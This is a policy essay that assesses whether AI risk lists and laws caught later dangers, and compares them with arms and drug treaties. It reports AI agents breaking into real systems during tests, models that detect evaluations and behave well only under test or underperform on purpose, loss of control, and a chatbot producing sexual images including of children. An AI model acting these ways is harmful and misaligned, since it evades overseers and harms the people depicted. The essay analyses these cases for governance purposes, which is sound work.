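The philosophical paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to defining the field by the catastrophes that future AI might cause. It argues that this definition sidelines bias, misinformation, privacy, and economic and environmental harm, even though all of them are plainly safety issues.

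In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, African researchers Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) argue that African views have had little influence on the AI safety agenda, and that a focus on technical dangers could lead governments to overlook social and economic ones. Their examples include altered audio clips that spread during Kenya's 2022 election, hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war, and dependence on American and Chinese companies for computing. Of the African states measured, only 26.8 per cent showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Kenya belongs to the international network, but when the paper was written, no African country had a dedicated safety institute.

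They propose an African institute and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. They also fit their concerns under the International AI Safety Report's three broad headings, so the neglect they describe has more to do with who holds the money and expertise than with the headings.

The institutes defend their focus as a division of labour. Britain's agenda prioritises work that a government research body can do best. Its staff can test models before release and consult the intelligence services, which a university usually can't do. Reuel and colleagues found that outside researchers' reports on matters such as bias and harmful content averaged 2.64 for detail on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.77 for the developers' own. This offers some support for the defence, because it shows that others are doing this work without the institutes. But outsiders can't measure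 energy use or moderators' working conditions unless companies disclose the information, and a government body might be well placed to fill those gaps.

UK AISI has also moved into some of the neglected areas. It set up its Societal Resilience team in response to harms such as chatbots influencing young people toward self-harm, and to the prospect of connected agents destabilising finance. Another team studies emotional relationships with AI and models that flatter their users. The risks the institute plans to track include market instability "resulting from multiple AI agents interacting", which is very close to the price-fixing example. No treaty required the institute to look for this risk, and its agenda allows its priorities to change as new evidence arrives.

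To prove crowding out, critics would have to show that money spent on biology or cyber tests would otherwise have gone to work on bias or African languages. So far the evidence shows only that attention is unequal. A government that cut its cyber team might spend the savings on something unrelated to AI. The crowding-out argument is stronger for things that are scarce whatever the budget, such as experienced evaluators, the few days of access before a model's release, and a minister's time.

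## Which dangers appeared after the lists were written, and were they caught?

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 produced the first international list of dangers from frontier AI, and the EU wrote its own lists over the next two years. Five dangers became prominent or well documented only after Bletchley: sexualised images made with AI tools, emotional dependence on chatbots and the delusions linked to it, AI agents that break into real systems during tests, models that recognise when they are being tested, and AI that carries out AI research inside companies. If written categories make regimes miss later dangers, regimes should have missed some of these five.

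A text names a danger if its wording identifies that specific danger, even if only as an example. It reaches a danger by stretching if someone could argue that a broader category or a catch-all clause covers it. Otherwise it misses the danger. The delay before a response also matters, because a text can name a danger without leading anyone to act in time.

Five cases are too few to give a failure rate, and hindsight influenced which ones were chosen. The cutoff is also unclear, because people were making fake nude images before Bletchley and only the scale was new. Choosing dangers that made the news may make the lists look less effective than they are, since dangers that regulators handled quietly would get little attention. But the sample can't include dangers that every list missed and nobody has noticed, which matter most here.

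### Sexualised images made with AI tools

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, runs inside his social network, X. European regulators say that in late December 2025 users could get it to alter people's pictures with simple prompts, according to Newser's *Europe Opens an Investigation Into Elon Musk's Grok* (2026). Many of the altered pictures were sexual, and some showed children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexually explicit images and 20,000 images of child sexual abuse in eleven days, Eunews reported. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives another estimate, from the same group and the New York Times, of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The estimates cover different periods and kinds of image, but both imply more than two images a second.

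The danger was already on some lists, including the examples in the EU's Code of Practice. xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, so it had to consider such images, but it could then have set them aside as not specific to high-impact capabilities. The AI Office also could not yet enforce the duties underlying the Code.

The AI Act's list of banned practices did not include this danger. The list applies to AI systems of any size, but it covers only the practices it names. Members of the European Parliament asked whether the existing bans could cover these tools anyway. The Commission examined the question and replied in March 2026 that they could not, even for tools that generate images of child abuse, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026).

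Another law, the Digital Services Act, could be used against X much sooner. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. On 26 January 2026, about a month after the trouble began, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done this for Grok, including whether it had submitted a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). X could be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But a small website that sells only fake nudes would not have these duties, because they apply only to very large platforms.

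Officials and legislators disagreed about whether the AI Act should name the tools. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, thought that existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, already secured some compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince*. Several legislators wanted the Act to name the tools, as Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reported. The lead members, however, left a ban out of their first draft of Parliament's position. Each side was partly right because the images themselves were largely illegal already, but no EU law clearly banned selling the tools.

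### How long the ban took

The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that eventually carried the ban, on 19 November 2025. Niestadt (2026), in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes the original proposal, which did not contain the ban, as mainly delaying deadlines and lightening duties. When the scandal broke five weeks later, this amending law was already under negotiation, so legislators could add the ban to it.

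| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The Commission misses its deadline to review the list of banned practices |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the amending law, without the ban |
| Late December 2025 | The Grok images begin to spread |
| 8 January 2026 | Members of a liberal group in Parliament demand action |
| 15 January 2026 | 57 members from several groups call for a ban under the AI Act |
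| 13 March 2026 | The Council adds a ban to its negotiating position |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its own amendments |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators agree on the ban |
| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament and then the Council give final approval |
| 8 July 2026 | Both institutions sign Regulation 2026/1744 |
| 27 July 2026 | The regulation enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban begins to apply |

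*Grok's AI porn must stop* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026) records the demand of 8 January. The EU signed the law 181 days after that date and applied the ban after 328 days. Counted from late December, signature took just over six months and application a little over eleven. The European Parliament's timeline dates adoption to 29 May, but both institutions held their final votes after that, and the regulation is dated 8 July.

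The EU moved quickly by its own lawmaking standards, partly because the ban was part of an urgent law on another subject. Rules on high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and legislators gave the law the highest priority because they wanted to postpone those rules in time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

Without that law, the Commission would have needed a new proposal. If it had made one on 15 January 2026, the day of the cross-party letter, and the proposal had moved at the pace of the Digital Omnibus, a separate ban would have applied in late January 2027. The Omnibus took 231 days from proposal to signature, and its ban applied 147 days after that. The original AI Act took about three years from proposal to publication. At that pace, the ban would not have been published by the end of 2028.

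The EU also had an earlier chance to act. The Commission is supposed to review the banned practices every year, but it missed the first deadline in August 2025, four months before the scandal, as MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) pointed out. A review on time might have added nudification tools, which were already publicly known, but officials might also have left the list alone because they lacked evidence of how far the material would spread. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the amending law through Parliament, told Politico that negotiators on the original Act had not anticipated how quickly it would spread, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*.

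### What the new ban covers

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two points to the list, one on realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, and one on child sexual abuse material. Companies may not market a system meant to make either. They also may not market a general tool if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and they have not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

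Suppose a company sells an image editor, and a customer types a simple request for a nude picture of a colleague. If the editor has no proper filter, both the company and the customer break the law. If the company has up-to-date safeguards and the customer gets past them only by heavily modifying the software, the customer breaks the law but the company probably doesn't. The size of the underlying model makes no difference, so the law also covers small apps that fall outside the rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk.

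The recitals to the European Union's signed amending law exclude cartoonish pictures and realistic images that do not reveal intimate parts. A convincing fake of the same colleague in her underwear would fall outside the ban, even though it might humiliate her almost as much. A narrow rule has good reasons behind it, including freedom of expression. But the list is still closed, and if the abuse shifts to images just outside the definition, legislators will have to amend it again. The ban has applied for only a few days, so nobody can yet tell how well it works.

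### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said when the 2026 edition appeared that the use of AI companions had "spread like wildfire" over the previous year. The report found evidence that some users were developing "pathological" emotional dependence on chatbots, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* says that companion apps had reached tens of millions of users, and that studies had found that some of these apps may reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous actions.

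The evidence is still early. A man who becomes convinced that his neighbours are spying on him, and whose chatbot agrees with him every night, might have developed the delusion anyway. Researchers are more confident that such cases exist than they are about how common they are or whether chatbots cause them. This uncertainty gives drafters a reasonable excuse for leaving the danger off a list in 2023, but a weaker one by 2026.

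None of the summit declarations since Bletchley that name particular dangers mentions this one. The International AI Safety Report has covered it only since 2026, under the heading of human autonomy. That heading covers loss of skill as well as attachment, and includes a study in which clinicians found tumours less often during colonoscopies after several months of working with AI assistance. The heading is broad enough that it may well cover the next danger of the same family without an amendment.

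The EU's Code could cover chatbot dependence in two ways, but neither is certain to apply. The first is as harmful manipulation, which the Code defines in terms of "strategic distortion" and the targeting of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A chatbot that flatters one lonely user at a time does not obviously do either, though a lawyer could argue that millions of such users are a large population. The second is through the Code's list of examples, which includes public mental health. A company would then ask whether the danger is specific to high-impact capabilities. If older models create the same attachment, the company could conclude that it is not and consider the danger no further.

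Companies that sell companion apps may not have to assess systemic risks at all. A companion app needs to respond patiently and remember earlier conversations more than it needs a frontier model, and a developer that builds one on a small model has no duty to assess these risks, however complete the list of dangers is.

The quickest legal response came from American state legislatures, which had no part in the summits. They introduced around 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). The report links the bills to growing use and to accounts of delusional spirals, emotional dependence and suicide. It cites a survey in which about half of American adults and 64 per cent of teenagers used chatbots. The first of these laws came roughly a year after the surge that Bengio described. This suggests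 that a danger missing from an international list can still prompt a response elsewhere, at least where many voters and their children use the product.

### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, and the Call for Control followed in September. The Bletchley Declaration had warned of "unintended issues of control" almost three years earlier, but it could not cite an event like this one.

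Two of the Code's mandatory risks, cyber offence and loss of control, come close to it. The definition of cyber offence refers to "enabling" large attacks, which suggests a human attacker whom the model helps. An agent that attacks a real company because it mistakes the company for part of the exercise has no human attacker behind it. Its testers may also still be able to switch it off, which would weaken the case for calling it loss of control. An AI company might dispute either category but would have difficulty disputing both. The Code's list of possible sources of risk also includes "lawlessness", which fits such an agent well. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter defines it as acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or to other people's legally protected interests.

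A treaty that used the International AI Safety Report's strict definition of loss of control would not have covered the incident, unless its cyber category included attacks that no person had ordered.

The break-in happened even though the danger was on the EU's list. OpenAI has signed the Code, and the duty to assess these risks had applied for almost a year. The incident shows that listing a risk does not guarantee it will be prevented, but it does not show that the assessments were useless, since nobody knows how many other incidents they prevented.

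The EU's weakness here was its lack of power, not the wording of its rules. In early May, 30 members of the European Parliament warned that the EU was "ill-equipped" for advanced tools such as Anthropic's model Mythos. An EU spokesperson replied that the Commission would ensure it had access to models, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). OpenAI's confirmation came just before that date. In November, about four months after the confirmation, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Call for Control was faster, taking about two months, but it imposed no duties on anyone.

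### Models that recognise tests

By early 2026, some models could tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a release for the report's launch. This fits awkwardly in a list of dangers because it hurts nobody directly, but it makes the tests for every other danger less trustworthy.

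Suppose that a model would do something dangerous in a share *r* of real situations, and that it recognises a share *q* of tests and behaves well in all of those. The testers will then see the dangerous behaviour at a rate of:

r × (1 − q)

If a model behaves dangerously 20 per cent of the time, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves safely in those, testers will see the dangerous behaviour in only 2 per cent of tests, one-tenth of the true rate. A state could therefore fully meet a treaty obligation to test for CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks and still learn very little about them.

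Seven months before the 2026 edition of the scientific report, the Code already listed a model's ability to know if it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk. Its definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. The Seoul ministers had partly anticipated the problem in May 2024, when they warned of models that evade human oversight.

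Besides naming the ability, the Code requires companies to use tests whose results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, and to give outside evaluators access to a model's written reasoning where it exists. Evaluators may find remarks in that reasoning that the exercise looks artificial, but this check fails if the model does not write such remarks down. Still, the duty to use sound methods applies to every danger at once, which an extra entry on the list could not do.

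### AI research done by AI

Of the five dangers, only automated AI research moved down a list instead of up. The Code's drafters removed its separate entry, even though the danger had been foreseen.

Automated research is also the hardest of the five to judge. Sexualised images had victims within days, but the worry about automated research is mostly about its later effects. A company's models could speed up its work so much that neither its own staff nor any government could keep up with what they produce. A regulator that waits for the first solid evidence of harm might act too late. As long as a company's staff remain in charge, only the Code's residual clause covers the risk.

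The Code does give the AI Office a way to see whether a developer is handing more of its research over to AI, without needing a named category for it. Before a company releases a model, it must send the Office a report describing how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. An official could look for this shift by comparing several of these reports.

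The report can arrive late, because a signatory must keep assessing risks while it develops a model but writes the report for a release. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it until September to design a successor, and sells only the successor. The AI Office might first read about the January model in the autumn, in the report on its successor.

Part of the trouble in 2025 may have been that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier. The Code's chairs complained about this when they presented the final safety chapter. They said the Office's few staff constantly had urgent deadlines to meet, and asked for a special unit to do the work. The Office's review of technical developments in November 2026 suggests that someone there now does at least some of it. The danger still lacks the separate entry it had in the first draft, just over two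 years ago.

### The five cases side by side

| Danger | Named | Reachable by stretching a category | Missed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | EU Code, as an example; International AI Safety Report | Bletchley's general concern with privacy | AI Act's list of bans, until December 2026; later declarations | Platform investigation after 1 month; ban in application after 11 |
| Dependence on chatbots | International AI Safety Report, from 2026 | EU Code, through public mental health or harmful manipulation | Declarations that name particular dangers | American state laws after roughly a year |
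| Break-ins by agents | Call for Control, after the event | EU Code, through cyber offence or loss of control; Bletchley, through problems of control | Strict definition of loss of control | Declaration after about 2 months; Commission's questions after about 4 |
| Recognition of tests | EU Code, as a source of risk | Seoul ministers' statement, through evading oversight | Any duty to test that sets no standard for the tests | Code's wording came before the 2026 report |
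| Automated AI research | EU Code, as a source of risk and a cause of losing control | Declarations, through loss of control | Models that companies use but never release, in rules that begin with a sale | AI Office's review after two years; no separate duty |

The Code does best, since it names or can cover all five dangers. But its drafters had an advantage because they finished in July 2025, 20 months after Bletchley, when people had already begun to discuss most of these dangers. None of the five tests whether the Code can cover a danger that nobody was discussing in the summer of 2025.

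The clearest failure was in the AI Act's list of bans, the only closed list in the table. Only the risk category was at fault, because that part of the Act applies to AI systems of every size. The Act's rules for general-purpose models had almost the opposite problem. The Code mentioned the images, but a company could still disregard them because weaker models make them too. The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is part of the definition of risk, but it works like a second definition of the model because it excludes any harm that a small model can also cause.

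The declarations had no category for chatbot dependence, and the frontier-model definition excluded companion apps that run on small models. For automated research, the larger gap is in the rules on which models count and when, because a company can use a model for months without selling it. Neither kind of gap contributed much to the break-ins. The existing categories covered them, but officials did not yet have the powers to act. Test recognition, in which a model detects that it is being tested, is a problem with testing methods that no category or threshold would fix.

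The hypothetical 2027 treaty, with its closed list and its restriction to frontier models, would have done worse than the EU. It could probably have covered the break-ins and some of the automated research. It would have missed the images and the chatbots because neither is on the list, and because small models can generate the images and run the chatbots. A residual clause would solve only the first problem.

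The closed list delayed action, but nothing here shows that a category stopped anyone from noticing a danger. The public noticed the Grok images within days, and the Code's drafters had noticed automated research before most governments had. Delay is a milder fault than the failure to notice that critics fear, though the difference did not help the people in the images.

### How much longer a treaty might take

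These delays occurred in regional law and voluntary texts, and a treaty would probably be slower. The EU has a permanent legislature that can pass a law without every government's consent. Parliament passed the amending law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026) noted that the text matched what the institutions had already agreed. The Council could therefore accept it without another round. Once in force, the law applied in every member state without national ratification.

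A treaty that could be amended only if every party ratified the change would have none of these advantages. The Council of Europe's convention on AI received one ratification in two years. At that pace, a ban proposed in late December 2025 could still lack a second ratification at the end of 2027.

A treaty body that could change an annex by majority vote might respond much faster, and a government could act at home in the meantime, as the American states did on chatbots. But the Grok scandal had almost everything that speeds up a response: millions of visible images, identifiable victims, one famous company, and a suitable law already under consideration. Price-fixing by purchasing agents would have none of those, so eleven months is more likely to be near the short end of the range of response times than the middle.

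## What happened when earlier treaties listed dangers by name?

Several older treaties are a better guide than EU law to how an AI treaty would cope with a danger its drafters did not foresee. Decades ago, their negotiators also had to choose between naming dangers and describing them in general terms. The Chemical Weapons Convention does both. The UN drug conventions rely on lists, the Biological Weapons Convention has only a general definition, and the Outer Space Treaty contains a narrow phrase that the Soviet Union soon got around.

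### A general ban with a list for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 parties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*. Under Article I, quoted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons without naming any substance. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has only types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection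 against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

Chlorine is a chemical weapon when an army fills shells with it, but not when a waterworks keeps enough to disinfect a city's water. If the waterworks kept a hundred times more than it could use, the quantity alone would be a reason to doubt its stated purpose.

The definition mentions the list only in a bracketed sentence at the end, which says that three schedules in an annex name the chemicals the parties have picked out for "the application of verification measures". Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, and states must declare the facilities that work with them and admit inspectors. The schedules thus largely determine where inspectors routinely look, but not what is illegal. A state that makes a weapon from an unlisted chemical breaks the treaty just as one that makes sarin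 does, but inspectors are less likely to find out.

### The Novichok agents

Soviet scientists reportedly developed a group of nerve agents, called Novichoks, that were more toxic than those in Schedule 1, but the schedules did not include them. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022). But the published chemical structures contradicted each other, and the board could not confirm that any of them belonged to the Soviet agents. The schedules did not change until after someone used a Novichok in an English city.

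| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Someone poisons Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury |
| 12 April 2018 | The OPCW reports that its laboratories have confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical |
| 30 June 2018 | A second poisoning with the same chemical, in nearby Amesbury, proves fatal |
| 16 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States formally propose adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1 |
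| 14 January 2019 | The OPCW's Executive Council backs the proposal, and Russia dissociates itself without opposing |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council votes down a rival Russian package |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both go to the conference of all parties |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts both, after Russia drops a disputed group of chemicals |
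| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect for every party |

The attack was illegal on the day it happened. Poisoning a man at his home is not a permitted purpose, so the agent was a chemical weapon under Article II whether or not a schedule named it. Britain could therefore accuse Russia without waiting for an amendment. Nine days after the attack, it told the Executive Council that Russia was very probably implicated in the use of chemical weapons, and that Russia had failed for years to declare programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia rejected the accusations.

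The amendment changed what states had to report. Suppose a defence laboratory had been making tiny amounts of a Novichok to test antidotes, which was a permitted purpose. Until June 2020, the rules for Schedule 1 facilities did not apply to this work. From then on, the state had to declare the laboratory, admit inspectors and report any transfer of the chemical to another country. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gave 2 October 2020 as the deadline for declaring an existing laboratory that wanted to continue such work in 2021.

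The decision came 633 days after the attack and took effect 193 days later. About seven months passed before anyone made a formal proposal. Guatemala and Russia had raised the idea in April 2018, but according to Kelle, those calling for an amendment had not fully realised that a member state had to request one. After that, the process was fairly quick for a treaty, given that the country under suspicion sat on the Council and objected at every stage. Its objections delayed the change but could not block it, and no state had to ratify it.

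Before 2018 the agents were unlisted and poorly documented. After the attack, the Scientific Advisory Board reviewed the literature and found no verifiable data on how toxic the agents were, how to treat exposure or how to detect them. The OPCW has since added several of the chemicals to the database that its laboratories use to identify samples. The lack of data fits the idea that regimes collect less evidence about unlisted dangers, but secrecy explains more of it. The governments that knew most had reasons to keep quiet, and diplomats worried throughout the debate that a precise description would help other people make the agents.

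### A longer list and the next poison

The three proposing countries wanted to cover variants that chemists might develop later. Instead of naming individual agents, they described two families in which four parts of the molecule could vary. Kelle estimates that these families contain about 3 × 10¹¹ possible molecules, not counting variants that contain rings. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven molecules. Critics objected that the broad version might include substances of fairly low toxicity, and that two families might not be enough.

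They were right that two families were not enough. In August 2020 someone poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, and the OPCW found a nerve agent that combined features of the newly listed groups but belonged to none of them. Kelle concludes that no list, "no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete".

The general ban covered this poisoning too. To investigate an unlisted chemical, a state can ask another for clarification, request an investigation of alleged use, or demand a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool. But each requires a government that already suspects something and is willing to accuse another. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put four questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them. A month later 55 states repeated the request, and they had taken no further formal step when Kelle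 wrote. Routine inspection avoids much of this trouble because inspectors visit everyone, so a visit doesn't imply an accusation.

### Drugs that stay off the list

The UN drug conventions control substances by listing them. *Scheduling medicines as controlled substances* explains that the 1961 Single Convention requires states to limit the production, trade and use of drugs to medical and scientific purposes. This rule resembles the general purpose criterion, but it covers only "drugs", which the convention defines as substances on its schedules. If a chemist sells a new opioid that no schedule names, the convention does not apply to it, even if the purpose is obviously neither medical nor scientific.

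The 1961 convention's schedules dealt with substances that act like cannabis, cocaine or opium. When amphetamines spread, the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs could not agree whether the convention could be extended to them. States eventually decided that they needed another treaty, the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Drug Conventions Scheduling procedures*. Brookings' *Synthetic drug threats require a new international treaty* argues that today's drugs require yet another.

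For a single substance, amendment is much easier. A World Health Organization expert committee assesses the drug and makes a recommendation, then the Commission votes. But there are now too many substances for this procedure to keep up. The UN calls drugs that the treaties did not control "new psychoactive substances". In mid-2012 they outnumbered controlled drugs for the first time, by 251 to 234, according to UNODC's *New psychoactive substances (NPS)*. By August 2026, 155 countries and territories had reported 1,525 of them (UNODC, 2026). About 87 have been scheduled since 2014, or roughly 6 per cent of the total, according to *How can we facilitate research on the risks and potential benefits* (Ramaekers, Bade and Hall, 2026).

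The backlog keeps growing. UNODC's *NPS>>Supply* reports that 118 new substances appeared in 2024, while the Commission scheduled five in March 2025 and three a year later. Most new drugs disappear without anyone banning them, and the average one lasts less than two years on a national market. The committee therefore reasonably leaves the other 94 per cent unscheduled and saves its time for drugs that persist and do harm.

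How long this takes varies a good deal. UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) gives dates for the three drugs in the latest round:

| Substance | First reported | Commission's vote | In force | Years from first report to vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene, an opioid | 2023 | March 2026 | 29 May 2026 | About 3 |
| N-desethyl etonitazene, an opioid | 2021 | March 2026 | 29 May 2026 | About 5 |
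| MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic cannabinoid | 2015 | March 2026 | 25 November 2026 | About 11 |

Three cases are too few for a reliable average, and the longest delay looks worse than it was. Countries reported MDMB-FUBINACA only five times in 2023 and 18 times in 2024, and most of the known toxicology cases date from 2024 and 2025. The delay was about two years if counted from when the drug began to spread. A lawyer who addressed the Commission in 2024 said that the standard process takes several months to a year at best, and that countries take even longer to act at home, according to CND Blog's *CND intersessional session 5 legal scientific and regulatory challenges in scheduling substances* (2024). The treaties also allow provisional control, which could be faster. Still, even the three-year delay in the first row is longer than a typical new drug stays on the market.

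### How makers design around a list

Much of this turnover is deliberate. A chemist alters a small part of a controlled drug's molecule to make a legally different substance with a similar effect on the brain. UNODC's *What are NPS?* describes this as a way to circumvent drug controls. When the Commission lists the new version, the chemist can alter it again. Countries have identified at least 34 nitazenes, a family of opioids often stronger than fentanyl, since the first report in 2019, according to UNODC's *Opioids>>Emerging threats*.

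Some governments have responded by banning whole families of drugs, or anything chemically similar to a controlled drug. China controlled the nitazenes as a class in July 2025. UNODC reports that detections of a different family, the orphines, then rose, and that one of these, cychlorphine, has turned up in 78 fatal overdoses. The nitazenes themselves had spread after several countries banned fentanyl and its relatives as a class. This sequence suggests that listing a whole class makes evasion harder but doesn't end it, because makers have to find a new family instead of a new variant. But cychlorphine was already increasing in 2024, so China's ban cannot fully explain its rise.

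As early as 1996, the UN's Economic and Social Council asked for a surveillance list of unlisted substances that traffickers were known to use, according to *Mapping novel psychoactive substances policy in the EU*. UNODC's early warning system now tracks hundreds of such substances and where each one turns up. Officials can therefore detect new drugs, but the treaties give them no power over a drug until the Commission votes. By contrast, the law already covered the Novichoks, but inspectors had no routine way to look for them.

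Removing an entry from a list can also take a long time. The Commission took cannabis off the strictest schedule of the 1961 convention in 2020, after 59 years, by 27 votes to 25. Ramaekers and colleagues compare drug scheduling to a ratchet, because removing a restriction takes stronger evidence than imposing one, and the restriction hinders the research that could supply that evidence. This is lock-in in the strict sense, and an AI agreement could produce something similar if, for example, its rules on dangerous models kept outside researchers from studying whether those models were dangerous.

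*Scheduling of Newly Emerging Drugs* takes a more favourable view of scheduling. It looked at decisions on 63 substances and judged that the process worked reasonably well, with at most seven American decisions that might count as errors. Its evidence concerns whether authorities reached the right answer about the drugs they considered, and tells us less about the drugs that never reached them. It also dates from 2012, when there were about a sixth as many.

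### A general definition without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a general ban but does not list specific agents. It prohibits germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Its drafters finished when genetic engineering was barely beginning, yet the ban covers a virus that somebody designs next year with the help of an AI model.

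The convention, however, has no inspectorate and no list of germs or laboratories to guide inspections. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for years, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. States began negotiating an inspection system in 1995, including lists of agents that would help to decide which laboratories had to report. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

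A list would not by itself have exposed the Soviet programme. The programme worked on anthrax and smallpox, which any list would have included, but no inspectors had a right to enter the buildings. On this record, a general definition is safer than a list only because it stops a state from arguing that unlisted work is legal, which is a narrower advantage than critics of lists sometimes suggest. A state that lies about its laboratories never has to make that argument.

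### "In orbit"

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had a different fault. Its parties agreed not to place in orbit around the Earth "any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or any other weapons of mass destruction. This clause defined the weapons broadly but their location narrowly. The Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, a missile that came down before completing an orbit, did not break the treaty because, on the usual reading, an object is not in orbit until it has circled the planet once.

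The gap mattered because the weapon could approach from directions that American early-warning radar did not cover. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the United States eventually removed this advantage by extending its warning systems. The 1979 ban listed fractional orbital missiles by name, but it was part of the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, which never entered into force, so better radar dealt with the danger before better treaty language did.

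A general clause about weapons of mass destruction could not have helped here, since nobody doubted that the warhead was nuclear. The phrase "in orbit" determined what the treaty covered, as a model definition does in an AI agreement. A broad description of the dangers doesn't help if the dangerous model is too small to meet that definition.

### Why inspection falls behind first

The parties to a treaty have reasons to adopt a list for inspection, even where their ban is general. A court can judge purpose after the fact, from what a person did with a chemical and wrote about it, but an inspector at a factory cannot test for intention. She needs to know which drums to sample, and the owner needs to know which records to keep. Kelle notes that a chemist can easily compare a molecule with the description in a schedule, but that this is impractical for many of the officials who carry out the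 treaty. Governments also want limits on what foreign inspectors may ask their companies to show.

An outdated list weakens routine verification first. The Novichoks were illegal under the chemical treaty for the 23 years in which no schedule named them, but its routine inspections did not target them. An AI agreement with the same structure would probably have the same weakness. Price-fixing agents might breach its general ban from the first day, but testers working from a list of CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks would not run the simulated markets that reveal price-fixing. The imaginary treaty of 2027 would do worse because, like the drug conventions, it has a list but no general ban. The EU's Code of Practice goes further than the chemical treaty in one respect, by requiring companies to search for unlisted dangers before anyone is hurt.

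The general purpose criterion would transfer badly to AI. It depends on intent, which suits weapons because people make them to harm others. But a company that trains a model good at virology usually means to sell it to researchers. Nobody intends loss of control, and nobody told the purchasing agents to collude. A general ban on AI harms would have to depend on what a developer could foresee or what the system did, and both are easier to dispute than the contents of an artillery shell.

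The drug figures don't apply directly to AI either. Most entries in the drug schedules are single molecules, so a small chemical change is enough to put a drug outside them, much as a developer can stay under a compute threshold by ending a training run early. It is harder to fall outside a category as broad as "cyberattack", so the drug conventions are a better warning about model definitions than about risk categories.

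The biggest difference is that a chemical's structure is fixed, while an AI model's abilities change with its tools, its further training and the computation people let it use. Several laboratories could independently analyse the nerve agent used in Salisbury and agree on what it was. Two competent teams could test the same model for cyber risks and disagree, and a customer who later built better software around the model could prove them both wrong. Inspectors under an AI treaty would therefore have to re-examine models they had already cleared, even for the dangers the treaty lists.

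## What would be lost if an agreement named no categories?

If an agreement named no categories, violations could be harder to prove. Negotiators might still prefer a treaty that obliges states to deal with the risks of AI, whatever those turn out to be, because lists become outdated. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention takes roughly this approach. It covers AI systems of every size and has no list of dangerous capabilities, but few of its duties are specific enough for one government to show that another has broken them.

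### What names make possible

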